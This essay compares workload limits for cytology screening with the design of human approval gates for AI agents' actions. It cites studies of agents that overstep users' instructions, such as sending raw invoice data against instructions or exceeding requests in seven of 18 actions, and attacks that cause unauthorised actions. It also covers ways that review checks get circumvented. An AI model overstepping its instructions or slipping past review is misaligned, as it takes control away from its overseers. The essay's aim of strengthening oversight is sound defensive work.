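Imaging machines complicated the rule because cytotechnologists no longer had to examine every slide in full. The ThinPrep Imaging System picks out 22 small areas of each slide for the cytotechnologist to examine, and a rival system, FocalPoint, picks out 10. She can report a normal result if all of those areas look normal, but she must examine the whole slide if she sees anything abnormal.

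When the FDA approved the two systems, it set limits of 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint. Laboratories disagreed about how to count slides that a person examined both ways. In 2010, FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* resolved this by giving each kind of slide a weight and limiting the weighted total to 100.

| Review | Counts as | Average time at the cap |
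|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected areas, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

If a fifth of a cytotechnologist's slides need a full examination after she has viewed the selected areas, each slide counts as 0.7 of a slide on average, so she can examine about 143 in eight hours.

Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, calculated that a person reviewing 200 slides a day has 144 seconds for each. Handling the slide and using the computer take about 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds to look at 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds per area. An organisation that sets a limit for any other kind of review would also need to subtract the time spent on such tasks.

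The FDA based the original limits for the machines on short working days. In the ThinPrep trial, the fastest person's rate of 230 slides a day was projected from an average of 4.2 hours of screening. Nobody in the FocalPoint trial averaged more than five hours. Elsheikh objects that such projections ignore fatigue and breaks, and that nobody in the trials reached the highest daily figures.

### Speed and missed abnormalities

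Two small studies measured what happens when people using these machines work faster. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three cytotechnologists through 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, then aimed for about 15% more than that. According to Elsheikh, Levi and colleagues used the same design with three people and the FocalPoint system.

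| | ThinPrep, usual speed | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual speed | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 | 77 | 114 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% | 1% | 6.9% |

The last row for FocalPoint counts only more serious abnormalities, so the two studies' miss rates aren't directly comparable. The true miss rates in the ThinPrep study were probably higher than reported. Colleagues rechecked every slide, but Elsheikh et al. cite an estimate that rechecking finds only about 30% of missed cases.

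The ThinPrep study's figures are also inconsistent. The three people's individual results for the fastest phase add up to 267 abnormal slides, or 8.6%, but the combined results list 300, which would be 9.7%. If the higher count is right, the fall from 10.4% could easily be due to chance. The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, was not statistically significant either. The larger changes in the FocalPoint study make a real effect more likely. But six people are too few to show how most cytotechnologists would respond.

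Even the fastest phase of the ThinPrep study was probably within the legal limit. Under the FDA's weights, 118 slides count as about 83 if a fifth of them need a full examination. The three people screened slides for an average of 6.7 hours a day, which gives a daily limit of about 84. A laboratory could therefore follow the rule while working at a pace that may increase misses.

Elsheikh and colleagues also asked the cytotechnologists how they had worked so fast. They said they had set themselves a quota, although the researchers had told them there was none, and two had used a timer. They had stopped glancing outside the areas the machine selected and stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues. They had also begun to treat subtle changes as normal.

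Test results for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, support this last admission. Among the slides they reported as mildly abnormal, the share that tested positive rose from 48% to 59% when they worked faster. This suggests that, besides looking at less of each slide, they were flagging only the clearer cases.

### Calls for a lower limit

In September 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these machines keep their average to 70 slides a day, counted using the FDA's weights. Elsheikh (2015), who led the task force, stresses that this is an average for the whole laboratory, not a maximum for each person. The task force also recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day, with compulsory breaks, and a full examination of at least 15% of slides. The last recommendation addresses one of the shortcuts people took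 when they sped up.

The evidence fits a daily limit of about 70 slides reasonably well. At their usual speed, the cytotechnologists in the ThinPrep study examined 88 slides a day, which count as about 66 toward that limit. But the task force relied on the same small studies and on comparisons between laboratories, which may differ in their patients and staff as well as their speed. *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), from the cytotechnologists' professional society, ASCT, agreed that 100 was too high but said only that 70 "may be more appropriate". It called for a larger study in varied workplaces.

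Gary Gill, a consultant, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower workload limit would help but would not be enough on its own (Gill 2012, in *Automated Cytology Workload*). The committee also heard evidence from the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP 2012), which cited a study in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported screening rates below about 70 slides a day. Only three reported more than 90. A limit of 70 would therefore have changed little for most of them, while slowing the few laboratories where rushing was most likely.

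The federal limit is still 100 cervical slides a day. New York's has been stricter, normally 80, though a laboratory director can raise it to 96 for an experienced and accurate cytotechnologist. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed raising the general limit to 100. Cytotechnologists would still have to spend eight hours examining slides to reach it, and laboratories would still have to set a limit for each of them.

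Gutierrez suggested in 2016 that the imaging system could calculate a limit for each person, starting with the median time for each kind of review and adjusting for how that person had worked over the previous two to four weeks. This would allow for real differences between people, but it might also raise the limit for someone who started to rush. He also suggested keeping the adjustment within a fixed range, which would cap that increase. A better safeguard would be to raise a person's limit only if her catch rate did not fall.

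Newer systems still need workload limits. Hologic instructs laboratory supervisors to set an individual limit for everyone who uses its digital system, which helps screen cervical slides with an AI algorithm (Hologic, 2024).

### How people get round the rules

The federal rule forbids laboratories to treat the maximum as a target, but a supervisor can create the same pressure without calling the maximum a target. Moriarty told Paxton of rumours that owners had told staff to finish 200 machine-assisted slides before going home. Such an owner could stay within the limit by keeping staff at work longer. Elsheikh describes laboratories that set "expectations" for each person and don't regard them as quotas, but the ThinPrep study suggests that staff may not notice the difference.

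Personal limits can also become a formality. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. He told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own staff exceeding the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had examined more than 100 slides, but often failed to adjust the limit for the hours worked. When he did the calculation himself, the violations surprised them. The penalty for a violation is that the laboratory has to re-examine every slide from that day.

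Moriarty still credits workload limits with helping to improve the quality of screening since 1988. Other reforms took effect over the same period, including more checks of past slides, so her judgement doesn't establish how much the limits contributed. A cap of 100 slides a day plausibly made a big difference for someone who had been examining 200, even if it does little for someone who examines 60.

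People can evade a minimum review time or a forced pause by handling several decisions at once. A developer with ten prompts open in separate windows can let ten 30-second pauses run at the same time, so she waits an average of three seconds per prompt. At an insurer like Cigna, which let doctors sign denials in batches, a one-minute pause before each signature would allow only 1.2 seconds per claim in a batch of 50, so the rule would have to set a minimum time for each claim.

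A pause also gives people another reason to skip approval. Many Claude Code users already let some commands run without asking for it. If every prompt took ten seconds longer, more users probably would. The remaining prompts might then look better reviewed, even though fewer actions received any review.

### What the rules cost

A workload limit costs money because an organisation has to hire more reviewers or review fewer items. A laboratory where every cytotechnologist worked at the current cap would need 43% more of them to handle the same number of slides if each reviewed 70 a day.

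Higher costs can also harm the people a rule is meant to protect. Critics of the 1988 law warned that it would make Pap tests more expensive and that fewer high-risk women would have them. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* examined this concern with a computer model. If the law cut the share of abnormal tests that laboratories missed from 15% to 5%, it would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 average-risk women screened. That estimate does not account for women who stop having the test because of its price.

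The main drawback of a forced pause is the time it takes from reviewers. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day for 250 days would spend an extra 69 hours a year waiting if each prompt had a ten-second pause. Suppose 25 of the year's 25,000 prompts are dangerous and the pause doubles her catch rate from 15% to 30%. She would stop about four more dangerous commands a year, or one for roughly every 18 hours of waiting. That would be worthwhile if one of them would have wiped a company's customer database, but not if they would only have deleted a few test files.

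Her employer could instead apply the pause only to commands that delete or publish something. If these made up 5% of her prompts, the time lost to pauses would fall to about three and a half hours a year. She would also see the pause only five times a day, so it would take longer to become routine.

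## Design rules other than time

A ten-second pause before a deletion achieves little if the prompt doesn't show what the command would delete. Besides changing the review time, an organisation can change what reviewers see, which items they review, who else checks each item and what happens when someone refuses to approve one.

### Show the evidence that bears on the decision

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to her auditor. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks her permission to send it to him. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that describes only the last step gives her no reason to refuse.

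*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four interfaces for approving an agent's actions. Each of the 80 volunteers used one interface and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action, and another added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The *full log* also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The *consequence view* held the same facts as the full log, but combined the relevant steps into one statement above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

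| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

People with the full log took more than twice as long as those with the short description, and caught 67.5% of unsafe requests compared with 45%. They also refused more sound requests, so part of the improvement came from greater caution. Their higher d′ suggests that they were also better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones. The study may overstate this gain, because the two simpler interfaces did not show the user's instruction, which a real user would have written and may remember.

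The consequence view may or may not have reduced unsafe approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among people using it than among people using the full log, with a plausible range from about 20 points lower to 4 points higher. Only 20 people used each interface, and they were unpaid volunteers from social media who saw far more bad requests than most reviewers do. For violations that depended on several linked steps, each group approved 7 out of 30.

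Summaries of consequences can also be wrong. In a separate test, the software that would supply them missed 7 of 120 violations, and in those cases a reviewer might have read a reassuring statement about a bad action. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement to link to the recorded events behind it.

Better evidence mainly helps a reviewer recognise errors, provided she can check it easily. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In the branch deletion example, a list of the matching branches and their owners would meet that condition, but a paragraph from the agent about why the deletion is safe would not.

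### Spend review time where the risk is

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that tested a different arrangement. For half the women, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the software to help find cancers.

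Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with ordinary double reading. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer received a false alarm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44% reduction in reading. The sorting rule should produce about this reduction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader, so the average scan needs about 1.1 readings instead of 2, a cut of 45%.

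The trial tested sorting and detection support together, so it can't show how much either contributed to the higher catch rate. Most of the increase came from extra cancers found at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0). Cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, the catch rate overstates the benefit. Still, radiologists did 44% less reading without a detectable rise in missed cancers, which is reassuring.

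Sorting can make reviewers more likely to look, because each person has fewer items to read and a larger share of them contain a problem. But every scan in the Swedish trial still had a human reader, so the trial gives weaker support for letting low-risk items through with no review, where nobody would see the errors that the sorting software had rated as safe.

An agent could also ask less often by predicting what its user would answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 205 people about which data they would share and built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when the model was highly confident. But accuracy here only means matching the user's choices, so if she approves most requests by habit, a model trained on her answers will reproduce the habit.

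### Permission rules that users write in advance

Users could instead decide ahead of time what an agent may do. In August 2026, Yan tested this with the simulated assistant that went beyond its user's requests in seven of 18 actions. Thirty-five people wrote one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule allowed the action, required the assistant to ask first, or forbade it.

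The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules stopped about 40% of the overstepping actions, compared with about 60% for people who answered a prompt for every action. After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. Counting the time spent writing rules, people with rules saved only about 13 seconds, which could be due to chance.

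Most of the rules (114 of 140) told the assistant to ask, so they left the decision to the user. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, users approved 133 at a prompt. They approved 67% of the overstepping actions they saw, whereas people without rules approved 40%. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because people who wrote "never" for private information no longer saw those prompts, and the people who still did were more permissive. Selection can't explain the lower overall protection, because the overall figure counts the actions that "never" rules blocked.

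Yan added about half of this group's participants later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. Participants in every group reported high control over the assistant, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

A "never" rule can stop a bad action even if the user isn't paying attention. The 16 "never" rules in the experiment blocked 31 overstepping actions, but also 11 that the task required. For private information, "never" would have stopped every overstepping action and no necessary one, but participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Yan suggests showing users examples of what a rule would cover and offering narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person.

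### Judge before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who forms her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, which should help her recognise errors. In the experiments on imaginary aliens and photographs of meals, people who answered first followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. Specialists may respond differently, because they have more reason to trust their first answer.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own before seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap was smaller for findings that needed immediate care, at 67% compared with 65%.

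Those who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. On the findings where experts are most likely to agree, those who judged first were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but slightly less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are uncertain. If they are real and the AI is right 94% of the time, as it was across all findings, judging first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

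The extra step did not visibly slow the radiologists, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study this small could easily have missed a moderate delay.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found a clearer disadvantage to forming an opinion before consulting the AI. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after forming their own opinion and 85% when they consulted it first. The gap between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who kept their own answers over the AI's risked a lower score.

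An organisation therefore has to decide which mistake matters more. Judging first suits decisions where approving a bad proposal does much more harm than refusing a sound one. Average accuracy isn't enough to make this choice, as Benk and Miller (2026) show in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. In their experiment with 290 people, participants performed equally well whether an interface recommended an answer or helped them test hypotheses. But those who received recommendations accepted weaker evidence, which changed the kinds of error they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

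The method can also fail or annoy people. According to *AI Watchdog*, three designs meant to make people think first did not reduce bias among 373 participants who judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduced overreliance were often frustrating or cumbersome for people to use.

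A developer can instead state beforehand what she expects a shell command to do. For example, she could select the branches she wants deleted before the agent lists the ones it proposes to delete. The software could then highlight any branch on the agent's list that isn't on hers.

### Plant known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she learns that it was a test and inspects the bag's image again without the added item. These tests are meant to keep her attentive by making threats appear more often, and they also measure her catch rate.

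*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million test items that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of images. To check whether scores on these items reflected how well screeners detected real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher scores also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation in score.

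However, planted items were easier to find than real ones. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but averaged close to or above 90% on planted items in the later years. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

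A fair score also needs many test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. A reliability of 0.9, which is safer if someone's job depends on the result, required 357 to 728 items. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, three of them planted, would reach 100 test items in about seven weeks.

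It is less clear that planted items improve detection. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared them with double reading in two small laboratory experiments. With planted items, one person searched each image instead of two, and the researchers used the saved effort to add planted targets, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in d′, a measure of how well they distinguished targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe also cite studies of cytologists and baggage screeners in which bursts of frequent targets did increase d′. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports experiments in which feedback did not prevent people from missing rare fake identity documents.

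There is therefore a stronger case for using planted items to measure how often reviewers miss errors than for using them to reduce those misses. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them to test whether people notice mistakes in AI advice, for example in healthcare. The organisation has to measure false stops separately, by having someone recheck a sample of the items reviewers refused. The airport system did not record enough to do this.

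### Use a second reviewer whose errors differ

A second reviewer gives each bad proposal another chance of being recognised. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. If their misses tend to coincide, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 30% and r at 0.5, both reviewers miss the same 19.5% of errors. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

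Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which two people searched the same images and together missed as many rare targets as the better searcher did alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's breast screening programme found only about 70% to 72% of cancers despite double reading.

Two reviewers can make the same error because some problems are hard for everyone to see. They may also be given the same incomplete screen or wrong recommendation, as happened when two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile. Or each may check less carefully because she expects the other to catch mistakes. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match addresses this last problem, but it doesn't help if both see the same poor photograph.

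The second reviewer should therefore work from different evidence where possible and shouldn't see the first reviewer's answer. The second reviewer may not need to be human. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which one radiologist and an AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. An AI makes different mistakes from a person, but a model reviewing a similar model's work may make the same mistakes.

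If either of two reviewers can stop a proposal, more sound proposals will be stopped by mistake. Two reviewers who each wrongly stop 5% of sound proposals may together stop almost 10%. In the Australian state of Victoria, a third radiologist decides when two disagree about a mammogram. This reduces false alarms, but the third radiologist can also overrule the one who was right.

### Make refusal possible

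A reviewer who recognises an error may still approve the decision if refusing would disadvantage her too much. At Cigna, for example, taking the time to overrule a nurse could lower a doctor's score.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why people may defer to a machine even when they could do better. A reviewer will accept the machine's answer if:

machine's chance of being right > her own chance − effort ÷ stakes

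Suppose a reviewer values the effort of solving a problem herself at $1, and what she personally gains from being right plus what she loses from being wrong comes to $5. The effort is then worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points ($1 ÷ $5). If she would be right 90% of the time and the machine is right 75% of the time, the gain is only 15 points, so she will accept the machine's answer. The proposed remedy is a bonus for deciding independently, but that could also reward people for ignoring good advice. It may be safer to reward reviewers for catching planted errors and to limit how many correct decisions they can wrongly stop.

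Refusing can be difficult for reasons other than money. A reviewer needs the authority to stop the action herself, unlike the analyst whose note about the site in Minab reached nobody who could act on it. Her employer should also judge a refusal by the evidence she had at the time, because she will learn to approve if she faces criticism for every refusal that turns out to be unnecessary.

A *safe default* protects against a different failure, in which nobody decides or the evidence is missing. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software by having it block actions that broke the user's instructions or that it could not classify. In 120 attacks on each of two small AI models, the number that caused an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the software could observe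 only part of what the agent did, blocking every unclear case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unclear cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

Approval also has to come while a person can still change the outcome, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints at those points. It says a request for a decision should state what is at stake, list the options, make a recommendation and explain why the system can't decide alone. Most of this should help, but Benk and Miller's results suggest that the recommendation may lower the reviewer's standard of evidence, so the system could withhold it until she has answered.

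Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a missed error without changing the share of errors that reviewers catch. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. A company could keep deleted branches in an archive for 30 days, so that colleagues have time to notice the loss. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out a password, still need approval in advance.

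### An approval gate with a target

Suppose a company's coding agents propose 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. The company wants to stop at least 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stop no more than 0.5% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

Most actions run in a sandbox without approval. Software sends an action to people if it deletes, publishes or changes anything outside the sandbox. This rule selects 2,000 actions, including 97 of the dangerous ones. Each of the 2,000 waits until two people approve it.

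For a branch deletion, the developer first selects the branches she wants to remove. She then sees her original instruction and the branches the command would delete, with any differences highlighted. A colleague checks the server's record of who has used each branch recently, without seeing the developer's answer or the agent's explanation. Either can refuse without having to justify it to a manager.

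Each review takes a minute. The developer catches 85% of the dangerous actions, more than the 76% that Hossain's volunteers caught with the consequence view. The colleague catches only 60% of those the developer misses, because some errors are hard for both. Each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of the sound actions.

| | Dangerous actions | Sound actions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by agents | 100 | 99,900 |
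| Sent to reviewers | 97 | 1,903 |
| Stopped by the developer | 82 | 95 |
| Stopped only by the colleague | 9 | 90 |
| Carried out | 9 | 99,715 |

The gate stops 91% of the dangerous actions and 0.2% of the sound ones, so it meets both targets. With the developer alone, it would stop only 82% of the dangerous ones. The reviews take about 67 hours a month. If the company spread those hours over all 100,000 actions, each would get 2.4 seconds. Nine dangerous actions still go ahead. If six of them are deletions the company can reverse, three cause lasting harm.

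To check these rates, the company plants 60 dangerous requests a month among those that reach reviewers, and blocks them from running even if both people approve. After six months it can estimate the reviewers' combined catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The company also has to test the sorting software, which let three dangerous actions through. It can plant 200 dangerous actions before the sorting step and count how many reach a reviewer. Sampling the actions that skipped review would be almost useless, because a random sample of 400 would have only about a 1% chance of containing one of the three. Planted actions only cover the kinds of mistake somebody has thought of, so the company should add new ones after every real incident.

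If the reviewers' catch rate falls, logs can show whether they are looking at the evidence, and an untimed test can show whether they recognise errors when they do look. If they recognise errors but still approve the decisions, the company should ask them what they expected to happen if they refused.
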